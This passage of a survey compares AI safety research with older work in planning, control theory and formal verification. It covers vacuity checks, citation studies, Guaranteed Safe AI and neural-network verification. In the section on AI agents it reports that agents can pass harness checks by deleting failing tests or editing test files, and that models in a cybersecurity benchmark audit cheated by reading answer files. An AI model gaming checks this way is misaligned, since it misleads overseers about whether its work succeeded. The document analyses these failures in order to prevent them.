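2. Find the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals.
3. In the real world, look for a policy that avoids the first set and visits the second.
4. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, for example "do I need to avoid this?", and try again.

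Each step is a linear program or a series of them. Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of gridworld in which the person was wrong about something, such as the location of obstacles. It asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid's type and size, and took under five minutes even on the largest. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But this version couldn't ask questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach makes better use of the same information.

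The method requires an exact description of what the person believes about the world, and it assumes that the person expects the robot to act optimally. It also doesn't cover plain coding errors in the reward.

The paper itself contains a vacuous specification. The linear program in step 3 should make the robot visit the goal states, but the printed constraint only requires the frequency of visits, plus a nonnegative term, to be at least zero. Every policy satisfies this, including one that never visits a goal. A vacuity check would flag the constraint because deleting it changes nothing. The code for the experiments may well use a small positive threshold instead.

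### What carries over to AI agents

Vacuity checking carries over directly wherever the specification is still a formula. *LASA* uses it on properties that a language model writes for chips, and the check works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the formula.

The idea carries over less directly to the software that runs agents, called a *harness*, which decides when an agent's work is finished. It usually does this by running a command or a set of tests. "All tests pass" is true when there are no tests, so an agent can meet this criterion by deleting the ones that fail. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls such cases "vacuity", a term it credits to Beer and colleagues. It notes that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity, while agent harnesses have no equivalent check for their tests and commands.

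Developers can do a partial version of this check by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the tests still pass, which software engineers call mutation testing. This resembles replacing "**F** answer" with "false", but it tries only a few of the ways the code could be wrong, while the formal check covers them all with one replacement.

Making assumptions explicit is probably just as useful. Passing the tests is evidence that a program works only if nobody has tampered with them. An agent that can edit the test files can violate that condition, as the robot did with the door. Following D'Ippolito and colleagues' role-swapping test, a developer can ask whether each condition would hold whatever the agent did. This one would not, so the developer can remove the agent's access to the test files. Asking the same question would have exposed the problem with the answer files that Kouremetis's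 models read, since the challenges relied on the assumption that the only way to get the answer was to break into the target.

A learned reward is much harder to check. The reward model in a chatbot's training is a neural network, so it has no equivalent of the "**F** answer", and there is no way to tell which replacement would be the harshest. Researchers can give it nonsense answers and see whether the score drops, but passing a thousand such tests doesn't rule out a high score for a bad answer that nobody tried. Training also searches for answers with high scores, and some of those may exploit the reward model's mistakes. In synthesis, the robot can shut the door, but it can't make a false formula come out true. A model that finds a flaw in its reward model comes close to doing that, and a list of assumptions would include the flaw only if somebody already knew about it.

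The algorithm for non-conflicting strategies also requires a finite graph of everything the agent and its surroundings can do, a requirement most agents can't meet.

### Comparing the two literatures

The formal work predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Vacuity dates from the 1990s, and Bloem and colleagues credit the warning about forced assumption violations to a 2010 paper by Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli.

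The two literatures seem to have developed separately. Amodei and colleagues present reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal, and that idea didn't come from model checking. In their reviews of related work, Mechergui and Sreedharan include Weld and Etzioni but discuss neither vacuity nor synthesis, and Majumdar and colleagues, writing in 2019, don't mention reward hacking. The fields had at least some contact, because Bloem and Ehlers were also among the researchers who proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2017.

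How much of this is rediscovery depends on the kind of specification. Both fields observed that a system can satisfy the wording of a specification without doing what was intended, and this is the part of the 2016 account that comes closest to rediscovery. But the formal researchers' main results were methods for detecting or preventing particular forms of this problem, and Amodei and colleagues didn't reinvent those. The older methods apply, with some changes, to tests and commands in a harness, and *Bounded Loops* adapts them and credits the earlier work. The older work has little to rediscover about learned rewards, or about rewards like the boat's that measure the wrong thing.

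The older work would have been most useful to people who design tests for agents. After Beer and colleagues showed how common vacuous passes were, commercial model checkers began checking for them routinely. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of the same cybersecurity benchmark that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. In the new audit, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating when the models had no instructions against cheating.

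## What citation data show

The cases of side effects, constraints, safety filters and specification gaming rest on a few dozen papers that resemble older ones. They don't show how often AI safety researchers overlook planning, control or formal methods in general. That would require a count, across the whole field, of how often AI safety papers cite the older fields, and nobody seems to have published one. Searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, turn up none. A count may exist elsewhere, for example in one of the maps of science that research groups build from databases of papers such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

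*Out of Control* (2025) argues that much alignment research consists of observations about specific models and lacks the formal treatment common in control research. A citation count could test only part of this claim about methods, since a paper can cite control theory without formalizing anything.

AI safety papers are difficult to count by topic. In an early attempt to measure the field, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted papers published between 1985 and 2019 on topics such as reward hacking and safe exploration. The researchers adjusted their search terms until about 90 percent of the results were relevant, but for some topics, including verifiability, they found no terms that worked well enough. Verifiability is the topic closest to formal methods, so their count is missing the papers most relevant to this report.

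### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest study of how AI safety connects to a neighboring field. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword list and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They labeled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords their papers matched, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics.

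The 83.1 percent figure leaves out mixed authors, those who published on both safety and ethics. They made up 51 percent of authors with at least two papers, the only authors in the network, but the published percentages are consistent only if they are excluded. Safety authors collaborated with other safety authors 73.5 percent of the time, and ethics authors with other ethics authors 68.2 percent of the time. For each collaboration between the two groups, there were therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share within groups was (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1 percent, which already matches the published figure without any collaborations involving mixed authors. If the remaining authors had paired up at random, the share would have been about 51 percent. People who work on only one of the two subjects do mostly write with others in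 the same field, but about half of the regular authors work on both.

More importantly for the question of rediscovery, the study counts co-authors, not citations. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, and they considered citations a noisier signal. But researchers can use each other's work for decades without writing a paper together. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, mistakenly describe the study as an investigation of "citation patterns" that found "citation homophily".

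The study also compares safety with ethics, and none of its 12 conferences specializes in planning, control or verification. A control engineer who publishes on safe learning in a control journal doesn't appear in the data.

### Which fields language researchers cite

Better data on citations between fields exist for natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) followed about 3.1 million citations from some 77,000 papers. Computer science received 81.8 percent of them, linguistics 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent and psychology 2.6 percent. In 1990, computer science's share was about 54 percent.

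They summarize this with a diversity index, 1 − Σ *p*², where *p* is each field's share of citations. The index is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different fields. A discipline that split its citations evenly between two fields would score 0.5. Language research fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

Language research, which produced today's chatbots, clearly cites other fields less than it once did. So it is plausible that AI safety researchers who work on language models cite little outside work, but the fields in this study are too broad to show whether they cite the relevant research on planning, control and verification. Planning and most of formal methods belong to computer science, so if a paper on language models cites Pnueli's temporal logic, the index counts that as a citation to computer science. It would count most citations to control theory under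 engineering or mathematics, without separating them from other citations to those fields.

Maps of AI research can also be too broad to isolate work on safety. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) groups papers by similar content and finds that language processing and web search have relatively weak connections to other areas. Areas of that size are useful for following AI as a whole, but each contains thousands of papers unrelated to safety.

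### How old the references are

Many of the results in question date from the 1950s to the 1990s, so it also matters how far back AI researchers look. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) measured the age of references, meaning the number of years between the cited paper and the citing paper, in about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 subject areas.

| Subject area on arXiv | Mean age in 2013 (years) | Mean age in 2022 (years) |
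| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Language | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

The average for the four AI areas fell from above 12 years to below 7. Some of this drop comes from the artificial intelligence category, whose average fell by more than five years between 2013 and 2014. Without that category, the average still fell from 10.5 to 6.6 years.

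Nguyen and Eger attribute the change to the speed of the field. In their data, the number of AI papers per year grew from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022, or roughly 32 percent a year. Growth alone can lower the average age of references, even if researchers neither forget old papers nor prefer recent ones. Suppose they chose references at random from everything their field had ever published. If the field had always grown by 5 percent a year, the average reference would be about 20 years old. At 32 percent a year, it would be about three and a half years old, because most of the literature would be new.

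Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) are more worried. Their paper *Forgotten Knowledge* studied about 71,500 natural language processing papers and found that 62 percent of cited papers came from the previous five years. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30 percent by 2014, then fell to about 17.5 percent by 2021. The researchers call the failure to cite enough good, relevant past work "citational amnesia".

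However, Singh and colleagues report that the average number of references per paper rose by 42 percent between 2014 and 2021. Combining this with the fall in the share of old references suggests that the average paper cited only about 17 percent fewer old references. Most of the fall in share came from adding new references.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) dispute the growth explanation in *Citation Amnesia*. They sampled papers from 20 fields in OpenAlex, covering 1980 to 2023, and found that the mean age of references had recently fallen in many fields, including the humanities. It fell most in language research, by 12.8 percent from its peak, and in machine learning, by 5.5 percent. To adjust for growth, they divided the mean age of a field's references by the logarithm of the number of papers it published that year. Language research still showed a decline of 10.4 percent, so they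 concluded that growth wasn't the direct cause.

This adjustment can't remove the effect of growth. In the random-choice example, the age of references depends on how fast a field grows, not on how large it is, and dividing by a number that rises with the field's size lowers the adjusted age as the field grows. The declines in the humanities are better evidence, since the humanities have probably grown much more slowly than AI. But Nguyen and Eger found that references in mathematics and particle physics were getting older, so the two studies disagree about fields outside AI, perhaps because they used different databases.

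Neither side can say how much of the uncited older work was worth citing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure amnesia directly, because experts would have to judge what is "enough", "relevant" and "good". A paper's age is also a poor guide to its field, since a control paper may be from last year and a machine learning paper from 1990. Wahle and colleagues report in their 2024 study that when language researchers cite mathematics and linguistics, the papers are about 13 years old on average, considerably older than the computer science papers they cite.

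### Comparing pairs of papers

Testing whether researchers overlook relevant work from another community requires knowing which papers they could have cited and how similar those papers were to their own. Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) determined both in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, a survey on a different subject: systems that answer questions using tables of data. Researchers describe this work under three labels, which are table question answering, text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query) and data analysis agents. Gomm and colleagues suspected that people working under one label paid little attention to the other two.

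They collected 181 works, labeled all but nine, and extracted the reference lists. They then listed every *feasible pair*, meaning two works A and B where B came out before A or in the same year, so A could have cited B. In the side-effects case, Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 work could have cited Weld and Etzioni's 1994 work, so the two form a feasible pair in that direction only. Using feasible pairs prevents a label from looking neglected just because it has few papers or very recent ones.

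Among the 18,243 feasible pairs, the later work cited the earlier one 10.6 percent of the time when both had the same label. When the labels differed, it did so 1.8 percent of the time, about one-sixth as often. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Gomm and colleagues shuffled the labels among the works 10,000 times and recalculated the ratio each time. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a gap as large as the real one.

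Researchers would have less reason to cite across labels if the labels reflected real differences between the systems, so Gomm and colleagues also compared what the systems can do, such as finding the right table or presenting the result. Among systems with the same label, the citation rate rose from 5.6 percent to 18.5 percent as they shared more of these capabilities. Among systems with different labels, it never exceeded 3.0 percent. Researchers who had built similar systems were no more likely to cite each other across labels than researchers whose systems had nothing in common.

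One would expect this pattern if AI safety researchers were overlooking relevant work in the older fields, but the measure of similarity is rough. Two systems can both search for tables and still work in completely different ways. Similarly, a shield and a supervisor can both block unsafe actions but differ in whether they require that the robot be able to finish its delivery.

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (Pugh, Crossley and Hamis, 2026) examines citations in agent-based modelling, a method that several fields share. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, such as animals, patients or cells, that follow rules and affect one another. Pugh and colleagues used a language model to sort 22,936 articles and counted the citations among the 7,285 about biology. They then shuffled the subfield labels 1,000 times among articles from the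 same year to estimate how many citations would stay within a subfield by chance.

| Subfield | Articles | Citations that stay in the subfield | Range expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ecology | 3,654 | 83% | 58–65% |
| Epidemiology | 1,309 | 81% | 12–16% |
| Cancer research | 347 | 69% | 2–5% |

The table shows why a raw percentage can mislead. Ecologists and epidemiologists make similar shares of their citations within their own field, 83 and 81 percent. But ecology is so large that well over half of its citations would stay inside the field by chance, while epidemiologists cite each other about six times as often as chance would predict. Similarly, it would be unsurprising if 80 percent of AI safety's citations went to machine learning, because most recent papers on AI are about machine learning.

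The subfields even use different terms, with ecologists mostly writing "individual-based model" and the others "agent-based model". Pugh and colleagues point out that without similar figures for other methods, they can't say whether this degree of separation is unusual. They also didn't match articles by content. An ecologist who simulates wolves may have good reasons not to cite a model of a tumor, even if both models use the same mathematics.

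### What a citation proves

Both studies measure whether researchers cite each other, but rediscovery depends on whether they use each other's results. Gomm and colleagues describe a missing citation as evidence that researchers didn't engage with a work, not as proof that they hadn't heard of it. A citation doesn't prove use either. A database counts Amodei and colleagues' mention of Weld and Etzioni the same as a citation to a method that the citing paper depends on.

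Semantic Scholar's software marks some citations as highly influential, based mainly on how often a paper mentions the cited work and on the surrounding text. When Nguyen and Eger looked only at these citations, the references were about 0.8 years younger on average. That suggests counts of all references slightly overstate how much authors rely on older work. But if a paper discusses an older method at length to reject it, that citation would probably also be marked, so somebody still has to read the passage.

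### What counts as AI safety

Any count also depends on what counts as AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use the broadest definition in recent work. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential works, and narrowed the 2,783 candidates to 383. Safe reinforcement learning is one of the four main clusters in their map of the field. Their collection includes work on constrained Markov decision processes, and about a tenth of the papers present algorithms with mathematical proofs, often in the style of verification. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

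This boundary partly determines the conclusion. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning routinely cite Altman and often cite control theory. If their papers count as AI safety, then AI safety cites the older fields fairly often. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of 100 papers on safe reinforcement learning cite the older fields, and 5 percent of 300 papers on other safety topics do. The rate for all 400 papers is about 19 percent, but without safe reinforcement learning it is 5 percent. A reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two figures, even though the researchers' citation habits are the same in both cases.

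Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also define AI safety broadly, in ways that would surprise many safety researchers. The largest group of papers in their review deals with noise and outliers in data. But the review leaves out most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people are probably most likely to work without consulting the older fields. Roytburg and Miller define the field differently, with safety keywords that include "formal verification" and "reward hacking" but not "safe reinforcement learning".

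People disagree about what "AI alignment" means, not only about which keywords identify it. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings: making systems do what their users want, avoiding harm to society, and preventing AI systems from taking control. A method for keeping a delivery robot away from the stairs clearly fits the first meaning but hardly fits the last. Publishing results for several definitions is sensible, since no single one will satisfy everybody.

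### A study that could settle the question

Gomm and colleagues' method would need some changes to work for AI safety. Researchers would begin with two collections of safety papers, a narrow one on alignment and a wide one that adds safe reinforcement learning. Both should include preprints and forum posts, and links in a post should count as citations. For the older fields, researchers could use the main conferences and journals in planning, control and verification. Papers that belong to both AI safety and an older field, such as the one on shields, need a separate category. Otherwise, researchers would count borrowing between fields as citation within a single field.

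Researchers mapping AI safety citations should also extract references directly from the papers. Gomm and colleagues found 959 citations among their 181 works this way. Semantic Scholar had 809, and OpenAlex had only 109. A map of AI safety built on OpenAlex alone could therefore make the field look far more isolated than it is.

The hardest step is deciding which older papers a safety researcher ought to have cited. For each safety paper in a sample, specialists would choose an older planning, control or verification paper on the same problem. They would then find an equally relevant machine learning paper that is about as old and well known. Ideally they would do this without seeing the reference lists, so that the citations don't influence what they consider relevant.

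If the older paper's field makes no difference, safety papers should cite machine learning papers and papers from the older field equally often. Suppose that in 120 such comparisons, the safety paper cites only the machine learning paper in 13, only the paper from the older field in 2, and both or neither in the rest. These rates are close to those that Gomm and colleagues found within and across labels. If field made no difference, the 15 cases with a preference would be like 15 coin tosses. Two or fewer heads in 15 tosses happens about 0.4 percent of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation. The test would need more comparisons if the gap were smaller or if the same few older papers kept coming up.

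Next, two people would independently read every passage that cites an older paper and record whether the citing paper used the method, explained why it didn't apply, or only mentioned it. This would separate adaptation with credit from citation without use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is a partial model for this step. It registered a plan in advance to code at least 30 alignment papers, with a second reader checking the work, but it covers openness and independent checks, not links to other fields. In a pilot with ten papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share could still be as high as 28 percent, so a study of cross-field citation would need a much larger sample to support conclusions about individual topics.

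When a paper doesn't cite an older one, it contains no discussion of that paper for the researchers to read, so they would have to ask the authors whether they knew of it at the time. Pugh and colleagues suggest surveys and interviews for their own field. Memory is unreliable and few people like to admit that they missed something, but the answers would at least help distinguish authors who had never heard of a result from those who knew it and decided it didn't apply.

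## Whether the older results apply to modern AI

Some AI safety researchers leave out an older result because they have decided it can't help them. If they are right, the case fails the test of sameness, and they haven't rediscovered or neglected anything. The general argument for leaving the older fields aside is that their methods need a specification, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a set of states small enough to compute with, and that general AI systems, such as agents built on language models, come with none of these.

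Most systems fall between the delivery robot, which has all three, and an agent told to "start a profitable company", which has none. Many of the older methods also need less than the argument assumes.

### Specifying what an inventive agent should do

Joshua Achiam, who developed constrained policy optimization and later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later, Achiam urged alignment researchers to write a specification, with hundreds of pages on specific behaviors and acceptable error rates in each area of use.

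Steven Byrnes, one of the people Achiam was criticizing, responds in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a capable person can.) Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. These colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do, such as reporting a measurement at fixed intervals with no more than a stated amount of noise.

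Nobody could have written Jeff Bezos a detailed specification for running Amazon in 1994. The company eventually made a great deal of money from cloud computing, a business that didn't exist then. Byrnes thinks it would also be impossible to specify in detail the actions of an AI that could found and run such a company, because the AI would be valuable for working out what to do when nobody else knew.

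An obvious response is to specify only what the AI must *not* do. Byrnes replies that an AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If it follows the spirit instead, he argues, a single line such as "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. This second claim is too strong, because people disagree about what is bad, and a long document can settle questions that one line leaves open, such as how much medical advice a chatbot should give. But Byrnes is right that a longer document doesn't make the AI any more likely to obey it.

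One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that AI companies already write very long specifications of how their models should behave, which get longer as the models become more capable. Achiam's proposal therefore seems natural to people who work on current systems. However, these documents are in English, and a neural network interprets them. A model checker can't use them, so they don't supply the formal specifications that the older methods need.

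The older methods can often work from a much narrower specification. A supervisor for the robot needs a rule against falling, but not a description of how to deliver parcels well. Another commenter recommended the engineer Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, which draw on control theory. If lightning would destroy a machine, the designer treats "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, and needn't specify everything else the machine does. This works for harms that can be listed in advance. But an agent that invents new businesses may also invent new kinds of harm, and Byrnes's objection still applies to those.

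Byrnes also concedes much to Achiam. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and he thinks the first AGIs that get a chance to take power permanently will have to work the first time as well. He considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for such a situation. He doesn't know how to apply them to AGI, but suggests that the specification would have to describe the AI's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions. Both think AI will eventually need this kind of rigor, but they disagree about whether writing a long specification now is a step toward it.

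### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give a more formal answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of dangerous systems to supply three things: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

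The Guaranteed Safe AI paper adapts this design from earlier work and credits that work. It suggests that the General Problem Solver, from which Nilsson and Fikes took their planning strategy, was the first program with separate parts for these jobs. It also cites STRIPS and research on formal verification and control.

Their replies on specifications partly resemble Leveson's approach. Nobody can write a formula for recognizing a pedestrian in a photograph, but an engineer can still require that the car as a whole never hit a pedestrian. They also rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide, and they place English text that an AI interprets near the bottom, two steps above no specification at all.

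World models are harder, because a model of a person that is both accurate and easy to understand may be impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest giving the verifier a set of things the person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for every one of them. If the set is too wide, as with the child and the microwave, this requirement rules out almost everything useful the AI could do.

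They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model in three ways. One is that the verifier can account for errors in the model. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A plan that is safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ after *n* steps, which is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. They therefore also want software to detect signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system to take over.

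They also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough, in which case people could build good models of it too. This argument is less convincing because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret.

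Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

### The critics of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved how a machine will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to prove things about the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

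Dickson also discusses one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a system that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to cause harm. Predicting this from first principles would require simulating a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and estimates that acquiring the missing biological knowledge would take something like a thousand years of progress.

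An advocate of the approach replied to Dickson that nobody expects formal methods to guarantee every property one might want. Engineers already have rules for preventing many known failures, and formal methods can ensure that a system follows them. Dickson's objection is also weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues than against earlier, bolder proposals, because Dalrymple and colleagues accept either absolute proof or a proven limit on the probability of failure. Such a limit still depends on the model.

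The advocate added that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that really holds has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from a given set of axioms. If every program that never crashes had a proof of this from one fixed set of true axioms, a computer could find out whether any given program ever crashes by running it and searching for a proof at the same time. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no computer can do this for all programs. A real computer has finite memory, so a proof about it does exist, but it may be far too long to write down.

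The DNA example shows that whether a guarantee is feasible depends heavily on the property chosen. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. To prove this, an engineer needs a list of sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. The guarantee doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list, but engineers could plausibly deliver it.

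### Verifying a neural network

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but said formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. It is feasible for small networks, and even a tiny one can show why verification gets harder as networks grow.

Suppose a network has one input *x*, which lies between 0 and 2, and two units:

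*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1).

The output is *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and we want to prove that *y* is never negative. A fast method computes a range for each unit and combines the ranges. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same *x*.

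An exact method considers each combination of on and off units separately. If *x* is at most 1, the second unit is off and *y* = *x*. If *x* is above 1, both units are on and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output is therefore never negative. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools save work by splitting into cases only where rough ranges aren't enough. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

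These tools also need a property to check. For an image classifier, the property is usually that changing each pixel slightly doesn't change the label. A proof of this doesn't show that the label is correct. For a chatbot, somebody would need a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

Progress since 2016 hasn't closed this gap for general systems. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) calls current methods for analyzing AI systems insufficient and says most are specific to one kind of system or application. The 2016 remark still describes large language models fairly well.

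The physicist Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests replacing the network with a program that can be proved correct. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a short Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so users would have to run it instead of the network. Addition has an exact specification and a short algorithm, but much of what a chatbot does may have neither.

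### Proofs about ordinary software

Researchers have verified programs that people can read, but this can take more work than most companies would pay for. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, designing, building and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, and the proof is 200,000 handwritten lines long.

AI has greatly reduced this cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although length isn't an achievement in itself, since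 mathematicians prefer short proofs.

The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover all inputs at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 entry points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux.

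Claude verified ordinary software in this project. The proofs don't cover Claude or any other neural network, so they aren't evidence that AI models behave safely. They do weaken the claim that formal methods can't handle large systems. These libraries have an enormous number of possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them at once, and the main obstacle was the human labor of writing it.

People also don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is wrong, so the AI has to try again. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using such a loop to have AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications.

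Anthropic's project avoided most of that difficulty because "never crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any library. That requirement doesn't ensure correct output, since a library that decoded every picture upside down would also meet it. The same methods could help AI safety most directly if engineers applied them to the software that confines an agent, such as the program that controls which files the agent may open. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favors more verified software, but warns that it is no substitute for work on the AI itself.

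### Control theory for language models

Ullrich and colleagues, who work in control engineering, would like AI developers to use more of it, but they say that a direct transfer is difficult. Control theory analyzes systems through explicit equations, while a neural network's behavior is implicit in its weights. The two fields can also use the same term differently. In control, stability concerns how a system responds to disturbances over time, but in some recent machine learning work it means that a model's performance holds up when the data change, so a theorem about one kind of stability doesn't automatically apply to the other. Ullrich and colleagues propose new general definitions that engineers can later make precise for particular kinds of AI. They also note that control methods already protect some learned systems through safety filters.

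In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier goes further, arguing that control theory should be central to alignment. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical circuits to society, and asks what a controller could measure and change in each. The lower layers include power supplies and the scheduling of computing jobs, where ordinary control already works well.

For the training of the model itself, Perrier offers a simplified example:

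*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *u*ₜ + noise, and *y*ₜ = *c* · *w*ₜ + noise.

Here *w* is the list of the model's weights, *u* is the change made at each training step, and *y* is a score such as the toxicity of its answers. The designer penalizes both the distance between the weights and a target *w*\* and large changes. Control engineers know the exact solution. With a single weight and equal penalties, an error of *e* leads to a total future penalty of *Pe*², where *P* = 1 + *P*/(1 + *P*). Then *P* ≈ 1.62, and the best step removes *P*/(1 + *P*), or about 62 percent, of the remaining error.

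The mathematics is standard, but the example assumes away the hard parts of alignment. Nobody knows what weights a well-behaved model would have, and a developer who did could copy them. A real model's score also depends on the question, which doesn't appear in the equations. Perrier adds a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities, to infer the weights from the score. But developers already have the weights and don't understand what they do. The filter wouldn't find the weights anyway, because a single score reveals only one combination of them. If training noise affects all the weights, the uncertainty about the other combinations keeps growing.

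Perrier responds to the objection that AI is too complex for control theory by arguing that the field has tools for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can provide useful limits. But those tools need some information about the uncertainty. A safety filter for a car can allow for a wet road because engineers know roughly how much worse the braking might be, whereas nobody knows the corresponding range for a language model in an unfamiliar situation.

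### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write as specialists in the safety of critical systems. They describe how engineers develop something like an aircraft's flight controls in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system should do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards.
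6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify it.
8. Set out the whole argument that it is safe enough, with the evidence.

Machine learning makes it difficult to specify and verify how a system works. Developers of general-purpose models also don't know where people will use them, so they can't easily describe the environment or look for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave that work to the companies that build particular applications. A company building a tool that helps schedule hospital appointments, for example, can describe the environment in which the model will be used.

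They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Making proofs easier to produce would therefore mostly help with a step that aviation already does well. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI, which covers the environment, the safety requirements and verification but doesn't explicitly include finding hazards or checking that the requirements address them.

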